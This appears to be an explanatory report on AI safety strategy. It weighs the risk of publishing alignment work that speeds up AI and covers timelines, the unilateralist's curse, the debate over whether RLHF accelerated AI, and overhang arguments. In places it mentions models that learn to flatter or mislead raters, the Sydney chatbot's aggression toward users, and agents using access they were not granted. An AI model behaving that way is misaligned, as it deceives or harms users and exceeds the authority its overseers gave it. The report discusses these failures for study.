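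Everyone in these examples values two years at 8 points in the middling case, but much of the real disagreement is about that figure. If it is 10, the researcher's loss rises to 3.2 points and she should keep the original technique private. Someone who expects AI to do most alignment research might put it at 2, and then a technique that cut the middling risk by 3 points would be worth publishing. The dispute between Soares and his critics over serial time is about this figure, and an estimate of the overall risk doesn't settle it.

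### Weighting a hope and assuming it

The researcher thinks the easy case is as likely as not, so it gets half the weight in her average. Someone who acts as if the easy case were true gives it all the weight. Losing two years then does no harm, so any benefit, even a slightly better product, would justify it. Hoping for the easy case is fine, but this person has ignored the equal chance that it is false.

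People can treat the hope for safer AI the same way. Suppose the 10-point cut depends on the technique still working on far more capable models, on developers using it for the systems that matter, and on nobody else finding it in time. If each of these has an independent 50% chance, the chance that all three hold is one in eight. The expected cut is then 1.25 points in the middling case and less than 0.4 points on average. The lost time still adds 2.6 points of risk, and the researcher loses that time whether or not her assumptions are true.

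Yudkowsky warned against piling up assumptions like this in an April 2022 essay, where he suggested that people who expect humanity to fail should aim for "death with dignity". He imagines someone with a clever plan who reasons that if the plan can't work, everyone is dead anyway, so they may as well act as if it can. Yudkowsky replies that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Whenever they learn something else discouraging, they assume it is false too, and soon they are planning for a world that barely resembles the real one. He thinks a person could justify this at most once, and that people who do it don't keep count. He also thinks these plans are often harmful, because the people who make them dismiss every objection by saying that all is lost otherwise.

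Yudkowsky published the essay on April Fools' Day, but *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from the same month, treats most of it as serious. Its title comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind gains nothing by losing by less, and should plan around the few cards that could still win the game (the "outs"), even if they are unlikely to come up. For alignment, this means looking for plans that could work, or working on one step that any successful plan would need, even if the other steps seem unlikely to succeed. The writer considers this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a less depressing name, and agrees that nobody should assume a particular scheme will work.

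It makes sense to put effort where it can change the outcome. In the original model, the researcher can ignore the easy case, because neither the technique nor the lost time affects it, but she has to count every case in which her action does harm. If the technique cuts the risk in the middling case by 8.5 points and she considers only that case, she sees a net gain of half a point. But the lost time also adds a point of risk in the hard case, which she considers two-thirds as likely. When she weights both cases by their probability, she gains 2.55 points and loses 2.6.

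Several commenters objected that card players know which cards are left, while people working on AI don't know all the ways things could go well. They may mistake the few they have thought of for the whole set, and ruin others they haven't noticed. One commenter argued that if the next few turns might be less devastating than they look, a desperate gamble is usually worse than ordinary good play, because the player may be throwing away a game that wasn't lost. Someone who gives real weight to the hope that AI is less dangerous than it looks therefore has a reason not to stake research time on a long shot. The optimist who refuses to publish has a similar reason, since lost time does some damage even when alignment is easy.

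Yudkowsky's unit of dignity can also mislead people if they apply it to each case separately. He measures dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling a tiny chance counts as real progress. This gives people who expect to fail something to aim for, and when applied to a single overall probability of survival, it ranks actions in the same order as that probability does. But log odds can't be averaged across cases. Cutting the hard-case risk from 95% to 90% more than doubles the odds of survival in that case, while cutting the middling risk from 50% to 40% raises them by only half. The hard-case improvement is therefore larger in log odds, but to the researcher it is worth 1.0 point and the middling one 3.0.

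### Leverage under different timelines

The chance of changing the outcome also depends on when AGI arrives. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor use *leverage* to mean the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline turns out to be true. A person choosing what to work on should consider both the leverage and the probability of each timeline. MacAskill and Taylor compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

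Some people think work on AI risk has the most leverage if advanced AI arrives soon, because fewer people are preparing for that case and the risk of AI takeover is higher, which leaves more risk to remove. MacAskill and Taylor reply that a later arrival gives people more time to gain money, recruits and understanding. They put the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, at 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. But governments and other funders would also have longer to notice the problem, so each extra dollar or researcher might achieve less.

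They also think people have neglected how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a handful of people then seize power, or if a war ruins civilization. For each date, each of them estimated four probabilities, such as the chance of avoiding a world controlled by fewer than 20 people, and multiplied the four to get a rough value for the future.

| Full automation of AI research by | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
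|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's figures are lower mostly because he doubts that people with good enough values will end up with power. He puts the chance at 14 to 20%, while Taylor puts it at 55 to 65%. Yet both think a future without takeover is worth more if the date is 2035 instead of 2027, about 1.3 times as much for Taylor and 1.5 times for MacAskill. As with the researcher and the optimist, a large gap between their estimates has little effect on the comparison.

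By these estimates, cutting takeover risk by one point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Someone who could make that one-point cut, but who thinks 2027 is half as likely as 2035, would need to cut the risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 points in the 2027 scenario to justify focusing on it. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately have more leverage on short timelines. They doubt that this is true of funders, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, they tentatively favor focusing on dates around 2045, because they think takeover is less likely on longer timelines.

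They don't put much trust in the figures. Taylor calls several of hers guesses, and the two of them say that 2027 might have ranked first if they had made the estimates on another day. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that people should prepare for early dates even without such estimates, because it is easier to change plans if AGI comes later than expected than if it comes earlier. Delaney makes an exception for work such as building a community, which has to be done in sequence over years and can't be rushed at the end. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody has enough evidence to determine the date, and that this matters even more for how people divide the work among themselves than for what each person does.

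People can make more of a difference if AGI comes soon, but that is no reason to hasten it, just as a doctor's chance to save more lives in an epidemic is no reason to want one. MacAskill and Taylor expect takeoff to be slower if AGI comes later, partly because AI being hard to improve would cause both the late arrival and the slow takeoff. A deliberate delay wouldn't make AI harder to improve, so we can't judge its benefits just by comparing scenarios where AGI comes early and late. The delay would still give governments and researchers more years to prepare, but takeoff might be as fast as it would have been without it.

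### When many people can make the trade

So far the researcher has been deciding alone. But several people may have the same idea, and if any one of them publishes it, the others can't keep it secret. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful actions too common even if everyone cares only about the common good, because the person who most overestimates an action's value is the one who takes it. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

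Suppose a harmful action has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of making an error greater than 1, which would lead them to think the action is good. The chance that ten people all avoid this mistake is 0.84^10, or about 18%, so there is an 82% chance that at least one of them thinks the action is good and goes ahead. With four people, that chance is about 50%.

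Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to speak, but his hope that speeding up a dangerous technology would prevent something worse was much like the safer-AI hope.

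The curse is severe in the three-case model because the gains and losses are nearly equal. Suppose ten researchers each discover the technique that cuts the middling risk by 8 points, so that publishing it raises overall risk by 0.2 points. They share the worried researcher's credences, but each estimates the size of the cut with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of them put it between 6 and 10. Each publishes if her estimate is above 8.7, so each has a 37% chance of publishing, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of them does.

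Careful bidders avoid the winner's curse by asking what an item is probably worth if theirs is the highest bid, and so bidding less than they think it is worth. Each researcher can likewise ask how good the technique probably is if she is the only one of the ten who wants to publish it. She might then publish only if she estimates a net gain of at least one point, which means a cut of 12 points or more. Alternatively, the ten could vote and publish only if at least six are in favor. The table applies these rules to the harmful technique and to the original one, which cuts the middling risk by 10 points and is worth publishing.

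| Rule | Chance that somebody publishes the harmful technique | Chance that somebody publishes the good technique |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own estimate | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Each requires a one-point margin | 21% | 82% |
| Majority vote | 12% | 92% |

The vote does better on both counts because it uses all ten estimates. But the researchers can apply the margin without talking to each other, although each needs some idea of how many others there are. Bostrom and colleagues work out an example in which good and bad actions are equally common and estimates are fairly noisy. A person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four.

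### Limits of the remedies

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the most obvious remedy, having everyone share what they know before anyone acts, may itself be the action in dispute. Researchers can't easily discuss whether to release a technique without telling each other what it is, and someone who describes it to nine possible competitors has come close to releasing it. People who might have the same idea may also not know about each other. Even after a full discussion, people may still disagree, as the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and worried forecasters did.

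People who still disagree can follow a common decision while keeping their own opinions. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias toward action. Bostrom and colleagues prefer existing laws and customs, or a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. When a vote is impossible, a person can imagine one and act only if most of the others would probably approve, though this works less well if people overestimate how many others share their views.

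Who gets to vote can decide the result. If only people able to take an action can vote on it, the vote leaves out those who thought it was a bad idea and never learned how. For AI, this would exclude many of the most worried people, since someone who thinks nobody should build AGI is unlikely to work at a company that is trying to. People who can't act but would bear the consequences also have a claim to vote. National laws don't solve the problem if several countries can act, because the country that judges the action most favorably is the most likely to allow it.

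The curse also applies in reverse when any one person can block something good. Suppose a pause in AI development has a true value of +1 and fails unless all ten leading companies join. If their leaders judge it independently, with the same errors as before, there is an 82% chance that at least one refuses.

These percentages depend on the errors being independent. AI researchers read many of the same papers and tend to work for the same few companies, so they will often make the same mistakes. If all ten people made exactly the same error, the chance of going ahead with the harmful action in Bostrom's example would be 16%, the same as for one person, and neither voting nor comparing estimates would reduce it. The model also leaves out money and ambition. A company that profits from publishing has reasons to publish that are unrelated to the common good, and a margin for honest error doesn't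 correct for them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to conforming more. Fear of punishment, loyalty to a group and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people from acting alone, and many who did so anyway, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, were right. The essay recommends arguing about specific harms instead of using a general rule that makes people more deferential. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had followed their principle. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably disapproved of leaking them. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference.

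The strength of this objection depends on people's existing incentives. Scientists win recognition for publishing first, and AI companies earn money by releasing more capable systems, so deference does little to stop people from publishing ways to make AI more capable, and the curse has little deference to offset. The objection is stronger for an employee who wants to reveal that her company is hiding a danger, since she may lose her job. One commenter on the essay proposed that people think for themselves but draw on many views before taking important actions, which would keep the benefit of dissent without leaving the decision to the most optimistic person.

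Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if competitors would hesitate, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. Applying his argument, the researcher with the training technique can check whether other people could still stop a dangerous system after she publishes. If so, she can rely more on her own estimate; otherwise, she should ask for a larger margin.

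The curse applies more to some actions that shorten timelines than to others. One optimist can undo everyone else's restraint by leaking an idea once. But each additional investor in a company or engineer on its training team speeds things up only a little more, so Soares's point about small decisions still applies to those actions.

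## Safety research that also speeds up AI

The training technique in the earlier examples resembles a real one, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI who worried about safety did much of the early work on RLHF, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, which drew enormous investment into AI. People still disagree about whether the safety benefits justified losing time for alignment research.

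A language model first learns to predict text from the internet, so it may continue a rude message with more rudeness, or answer a question with a list of similar questions. To apply RLHF, developers have the model write several answers to the same request and ask people which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which scores each answer. Usually, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is modeled as 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are their scores. If A scores one point higher, people should choose it about 73% of the time. The developers then repeatedly adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

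*A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) recommends first asking what an algorithm's objective function is, meaning the quantity it maximizes or minimizes. In RLHF, this is the reward model's prediction of what people will like. People like polite answers to the question they asked, whether they are rating a model or paying for it, so RLHF made models both better behaved and easier to sell. UBS estimated that ChatGPT, which was trained this way, had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. But people also like flattery and confident answers whose mistakes they don't notice, so RLHF can teach a model to produce those too.

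### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in a January 2023 essay. He had long thought that the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with help from AI, to judge a model's actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action, and because a model might behave well only until it could do serious harm.

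Christiano had ideas for dealing with these problems, but before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human ratings was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong later. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could move on to the harder problems. He thinks it is hard to make researchers care about a speculative flaw in a method that nobody has tried. The basic method also shares many parts with more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers.

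He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF or a substitute. In his view, RLHF had so far had little effect on AI companies' income, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well, and there were cruder fixes for the obvious problems. As RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that companies would develop it without help from safety researchers.

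Christiano expects safety research in general to contribute only a small part of AI progress, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up. In a later footnote, he "wildly" guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not in the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. These last two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

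Christiano thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want, even if avoiding RLHF would slow it down. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public resists new ones. He also expects progress held back this way to come more abruptly later. But he doesn't think all work on RLHF counts as alignment research, and he wants each project to be justified by how it addresses an important failure.

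### The $10 billion estimate

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. He said it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and made OpenAI more valuable. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success because he saw no other substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model.

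Christiano thought other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and made it easy for anyone to try, and most people hadn't realized how much models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that a model trained on good sample conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also complained that if Habryka gave as much credit to every important event in AI, those events would together account for far more investment than there had been.

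Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than this suggests. Habryka guessed that total AI investment was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5% of it. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and estimated that an increase of this size might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Habryka's figure was eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending. He also thought ChatGPT might have changed the race much more than either of them expected.

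These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributes at least half the effect to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's figure for RLHF alone would be well below the one to four weeks he gives for ChatGPT, since he thinks a substitute for RLHF would have worked nearly as well.

Neither Christiano nor Habryka had a clean test of that. Christiano had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained with RLHF and the other only on answers that reviewers rated highly, and thought the improvement was modest. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that behaved aggressively toward users in early 2023. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka thought it was too badly behaved to be a viable product. Another commenter replied that Microsoft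 had probably just trained it poorly, because it repeated itself in a way that other models without RLHF did not.

One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies care a lot about bad answers when deciding what to release. This would explain why Christiano saw little difference in ordinary use while Habryka saw a large commercial difference. It would also mean that companies were paying for much of the improvement in behavior that safety researchers wanted.

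Habryka worried most about ChatGPT drawing more large companies into the race, a harm not counted in these weeks. He thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing leaders and would make regulation harder. A commenter answered that large companies often support rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't.

### How small speed-ups add up

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (February 2023), a reply to Christiano from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes his confidence that others would soon have done the same work. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so even obvious ideas could go unused. For example, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew for a few years about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, before it became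 widely known. Once it did, companies began to train models to reason this way.

Conjecture also argues that AI progress looks exponential for a long time, so a small gain early on can bring a catastrophe much closer. This is only partly right, because under exponential growth a one-time gain makes a growing difference to capability but brings every later level forward by the same amount of time. If AI capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it once by 5%, every later level arrives about 26 days sooner, whether the dangerous level is three years away or 20.

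More time is lost if the discovery also increases the rate of progress, for instance by attracting investment. A lasting 1% increase would bring AGI forward by about five weeks if it was ten years away, or about ten weeks if it was 20 years away. Conjecture's argument therefore depends on a claim like Habryka's about money.

Conjecture adds that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, the total could be large. If 100 researchers each brought AGI four days closer, it would arrive more than a year sooner. A researcher therefore shouldn't treat four days as zero. But the total doesn't show that any of them should stop, because their contributions to safety would add up too.

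Conjecture wants an overwhelming case before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment, because money and prestige encourage people to find arguments for such work, and because any one group can go ahead without the others. Both reasons justify a margin for error, as in the model of ten researchers who might publish the same technique. They don't by themselves show that the margin should be so large that a good case isn't enough.

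### Would someone else have done it?

People often defend research like this with the *replaceability* argument, that someone else would have done it anyway. A commenter on Christiano's essay thought this meant his work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a lot, since that is the main effect of most scientific work, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

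This reply also limits the credit he can take. If a company would have developed RLHF 18 months later anyway, he can count only the safety people gained from having it those 18 months sooner. His critics can blame him only for the investment that came sooner because of his work. Both sides therefore have to estimate how much sooner the method arrived, how much closer that brought AGI, and how much safety people gained from having it early.

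Suppose the worried researcher develops a method 18 months before anyone else would have. For each year that companies have it early, the extra investment brings AGI two weeks closer, so AGI arrives three weeks sooner. In her earlier example, losing two years added 2.6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, or 0.025 points a week, so losing three weeks adds 0.075 points. Suppose also that each year of having the method early lets safety researchers do follow-up work that lowers the risk by 0.1 points, or 0.15 points over 18 months. On balance, the method then lowers the risk by 0.075 points. All these numbers are invented, and the table shows what happens when some of them change.

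| Case | AGI arrives sooner by | Risk added | Risk removed | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 weeks | 0.075 points | 0.15 points | −0.075 points |
| Someone else would have developed it after 6 months | 1 week | 0.025 points | 0.05 points | −0.025 points |
| Investors respond four times as strongly | 12 weeks | 0.30 points | 0.15 points | +0.15 points |
| Follow-up work is impossible for the first 12 months | 3 weeks | 0.075 points | 0.05 points | +0.025 points |

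If someone else would have developed the method after six months, the benefit and the harm both shrink to a third, and she should still go ahead. So the fact that someone else would have done it makes a project matter less, but can't by itself turn a harmful project into a good one. The hope that AI is fairly safe likewise makes a risk–risk trade matter less.

Replaceability can help if the safety benefits come well before the commercial ones. Christiano makes roughly this argument for RLHF, saying that his team worked on it before it had much commercial value and that companies would have developed it by the time it did. If so, safety researchers got a head start while losing very little time for alignment research.

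But he concedes that most of the research meant to follow RLHF did not go well with models of GPT-3's generation and seems to have started working only later. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on much smaller models, and says he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and studied something else in the meantime. This makes his case more like the last row of the table, although people still gained some practical experience from the early work.

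It is also hard to tell whether others would have developed RLHF anyway. Habryka noted that before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other organization focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system, and it had many of the same people. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka objected that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would make AI more commercially successful. A better test would be whether people with no interest in safety and no contact with Christiano's group were close to developing RLHF.

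### What RLHF has made safer

In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) accepts that RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots, and that companies have had some success training their models to refuse dangerous requests. But he calls alignment work "a form of market-supplied safety", which companies pay for because customers and governments want well-behaved products. He argues that each improvement makes more powerful systems acceptable to the public and so speeds up their development.

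Nielsen, of the Astera Institute, thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give to anyone who used it. A company might align its own model, but a military or a terrorist group could use a different one or remove the safeguards. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful for making pandemic agents. Nielsen believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

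If the market pays for alignment work, however, a company that loses one worried researcher can often hire someone else to do the same job. The worried researcher's choice to do that job therefore speeds up AI less than Nielsen's conclusion suggests, but it also does less to make AI safe. This supports his advice to work on things that AI companies won't pay for, such as better governance and defenses against dangerous technologies.

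RLHF also doesn't show how a model will behave in situations its raters never saw. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that most AI research tries to improve average performance, while alignment research has to limit the worst outcomes. If a model passes 99.9% of a test, safety researchers learn more from the 0.1% it fails than from the score. A chatbot that insults fewer people has improved on average, but this is little evidence of what a much more capable system would do if it had a chance to seize power.

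The difference matters more when AI takes actions instead of just answering questions. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that an AI agent should do its task, stay within the authority people have given it, and resist anyone trying to take control of it. The usual tests record only whether an agent refuses or complies, so they miss an agent that does a legitimate task by using access it shouldn't have. The paper also claims that safety training can make a model less safe than it was before, citing an experiment on account deletion. As a position paper, it doesn't show how often this happens, but developers can't assume that more safety training is harmless.

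Some critics think RLHF makes this worse by hiding problems that developers would otherwise have to fix properly. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it, and that RLHF makes it easier to create the failures they most need to study, such as a model learning to mislead the people who rate it. He also doubts that companies would have turned to deeper solutions without RLHF, because they could have used other superficial ones.

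### Measuring the overlap with capabilities

Safety research would be easier to judge in advance if researchers knew how often it also made AI more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined dozens of models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a general capability score, which accounted for about 70% of the differences in performance. Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with this score and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, even if it had done no safety research.

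This was an important warning about benchmarks, but the correlation mainly shows that more capable models do better on safety tests, not that safety research makes models more capable. A larger model may give more truthful answers because it knows more, while a method for making it admit uncertainty might add nothing to its knowledge.

Newer studies have found a weaker connection. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models from the same developer and found that the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. After adjusting for capability, it also found that differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation on one safety measure and over half on the other. But it had jailbreak scores for only 22 models, and 11 of them couldn't be ranked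 on one test because they refused every request.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also found that capability and safety were only partly correlated. Training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerabilities substantially more than general gains in capability would predict. Developers therefore don't have to rely on greater capability to make a model safer, so researchers may be able to choose safety work that does less to advance AI.

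One candidate is the method in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text to the data a model learns from before developers train it to be an assistant. The paper reports that this improved alignment and only marginally affected general capabilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it has a low *safety tax*, which is the extra difficulty and loss of capability that the method causes.

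A safety method with a low alignment tax can still speed up AI. If it makes a model more trustworthy without changing its capability score, the model may sell better and attract more investment. Habryka thinks RLHF sped up AI this way, and Christiano agrees that RLHF affects progress mainly by making AI more useful. Capability benchmarks would not show this effect. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how much a safety method increased sales or investment, and how much of that money went toward building more powerful systems.

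### When caution stops safety research

Since almost any useful safety research might speed up AI, some people think safety researchers have become too afraid of speeding it up. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* distinguishes government limits and agreements between companies from "individual withdrawal", in which worried people avoid AI jobs or keep their research secret. It argues only against individual withdrawal, on the grounds that this does a lot of damage for a minor delay.

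According to the essay, if people who care about safety refuse to work at AI companies, the companies would have fewer such employees and so would hire fewer alignment researchers. The remaining alignment research would be worse because researchers would have less access to computing power and the newest models. Governments might also take the danger less seriously, since warnings about AI carry more weight when they come from people who helped build it.

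Secrecy has drawbacks for safety research too. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private by default. The essay quotes someone who had come to think MIRI was too cautious, even in conversations with other alignment researchers, and should have shared more. If building an aligned AGI requires knowing how to build an AGI, researchers who avoid everything that might advance capabilities may also avoid the work most likely to succeed.

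The essay doesn't estimate how much time all this withdrawal gains. That is a serious gap, because an engineer who leaves a company's main training team may slow the company down more than a researcher who keeps a minor result private, and the essay advises both to stop worrying about timelines. In a later comment, its writer says most people would do more good if they dropped the worry completely and asked only how to reduce the risk from AI.

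Steven Byrnes, who also opposes leaving alignment research to the last stage, agreed that many of these drawbacks were real. But he called it "a really bad plan" to believe that shorter timelines are harmful and then ignore that harm in every decision. Some actions bring AGI closer by a tiny amount and do much more good, while others bring it much closer for almost no benefit, and people can't tell which is which unless they consider the question. He argued that someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety should keep checking what they are working on, whether they are actually promoting safety, and whether the people around them are changing their views.

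Byrnes withholds some of his ideas about how AGI might work. Like people who make the replaceability argument, he expects someone else to reach the same ideas, but he concludes that little is lost by waiting. This makes sense if researchers have other useful work to do in the meantime, and less sense if the ideas would let them start important safety research years earlier. He does publish some of his work, and says he finds these decisions stressful because he never knows whether he has made the right one.

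## Whether going faster now gives more useful time later

So far, this report has counted a month of faster progress as a month lost. Some people think researchers would regain part of that month, because AI developers who use up the easy improvements now may have to go more slowly when their systems are closer to AGI and researchers can learn more from studying them. Speeding up AI would then exchange *early time*, well before AGI exists, for *late time*, when AGI-level systems exist or are close.

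### The overhang argument

An *overhang* is a stock of unused computing power or known methods that would allow a sudden jump in capability once someone uses it. Suppose governments ban all AI progress for five years while chip makers carry on. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years (an illustrative rate), a developer can train with nearly six times as much for the same money when the ban ends. AI might then go through several years of progress in a few months, leaving nobody time to study the systems in between.

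Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a version of this argument in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Of the four combinations of short or long timelines with a slow or fast takeoff, he thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were safest. He argued that shorter timelines make coordination easier, and also make a slow takeoff more likely because less of an overhang builds up. In his view, a slow takeoff gives people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

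One reader found this puzzling because companies in 2023 could still spend far more on computing than they did, so if AGI arrived before they had done so, they would have a lot of extra computing power to use on it. Another reader thought Altman meant that if people stopped working on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that it might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both are overhangs, but shorter timelines make the first larger and the second smaller. Altman's argument is therefore strongest against a long halt followed by a sudden restart. It gives much less support to publishing a technique when nobody is about to halt work on AGI.

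Grace collected several arguments for speed. Smooth progress makes it harder for one developer to get far ahead, and people make better decisions when they know what AI can do. If the money available for hardware grows at a fixed pace, a push now means slower progress later. And if people can only slow AI down by a limited amount, it may be better to save the slowdown for the end. She found these arguments plausible but thought each could go either way, and she knew of no decisive analysis. She points out that any year of delay, early or late, brings benefits unrelated to alignment research, because relations between countries change and public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020.

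### An exchange rate

In his reply to Conjecture's criticism of his RLHF essay, Christiano said it was plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring AGI only half a year closer, because investment, chip production and the training of new researchers all take time. Suppose that AGI is six years away, with four years of early time followed by two years of late time. A one-year speed-up shortens the early period to three years, but AGI arrives after five and a half, so the late period lasts two and a half. People lose one early year and gain half a late one, so they break even if late time is worth twice as much as early time.

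More generally, let *s* be the number of years by which AGI comes sooner for each year of speed-up, and let *v* be the value of a late year measured in early years. Each year of speed-up removes one early year and adds 1 − *s* late years, so it is worthwhile only if *v*(1 − *s*) is greater than 1.

| One year of speed-up brings AGI closer by | Late time gained | Late time must be worth more than |
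|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 1.33 times early time |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 times |
| 9 months | 3 months | 4 times |
| 11 months | 1 month | 12 times |
| 12 months or more | None | No value is enough |

Speeding up AI now brings AGI forward less if the rest of progress has to wait for slow things such as chip factories and power stations, or if somebody else would soon have had the same idea. Christiano thought this was true of RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting. Speeding up brings AGI forward more if an early success attracts money that gets the factories built sooner. With enough new money and new competitors, a year of speed-up now could bring AGI more than a year closer, and people would then lose time later as well as now. Christiano was confident that it brings AGI less than a year closer, but Habryka's worry that ChatGPT set off an arms race is a reason to doubt this.

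Late time is worth more if researchers can learn much more from nearly dangerous systems, if funding and political attention grow as the danger becomes obvious, or if AI does a lot of the research. Christiano thought most work by safety researchers was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to the catastrophe they are trying to prevent, though he put the average difference lower. Late time is worth less if companies spend it in the desperate hurry Byrnes expects. For the long conceptual work Soares cares about, late years are worth about the same as early ones, since a project that takes 25 years needs all of them. In that case *v* is one, and the exchange is a loss if AGI comes any sooner.

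The advantage of late time over the present also shrinks as AGI gets closer, because the year that people give up is itself later. Christiano imagined GPT-3 appearing in 2010 instead of 2020. He guessed that AI would then have reached its 2023 level in about 2018, so the ten-year speed-up would have shrunk to five, and the world would have had longer to respond. He thought faster progress did good until around GPT-3 and probably did harm afterwards, but that he might well change his mind if good safety work turned out to start only with later systems.

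The experiments in which Claude Opus 4.8 searched for alignment methods are some evidence that time is more useful for alignment research when models are more capable, since no model from 2023 could have run them. They make rushing AI development in 2023 look less harmful than it did at the time. They also make further rushing look worse, because researchers would lose months that they can now use for this kind of work.

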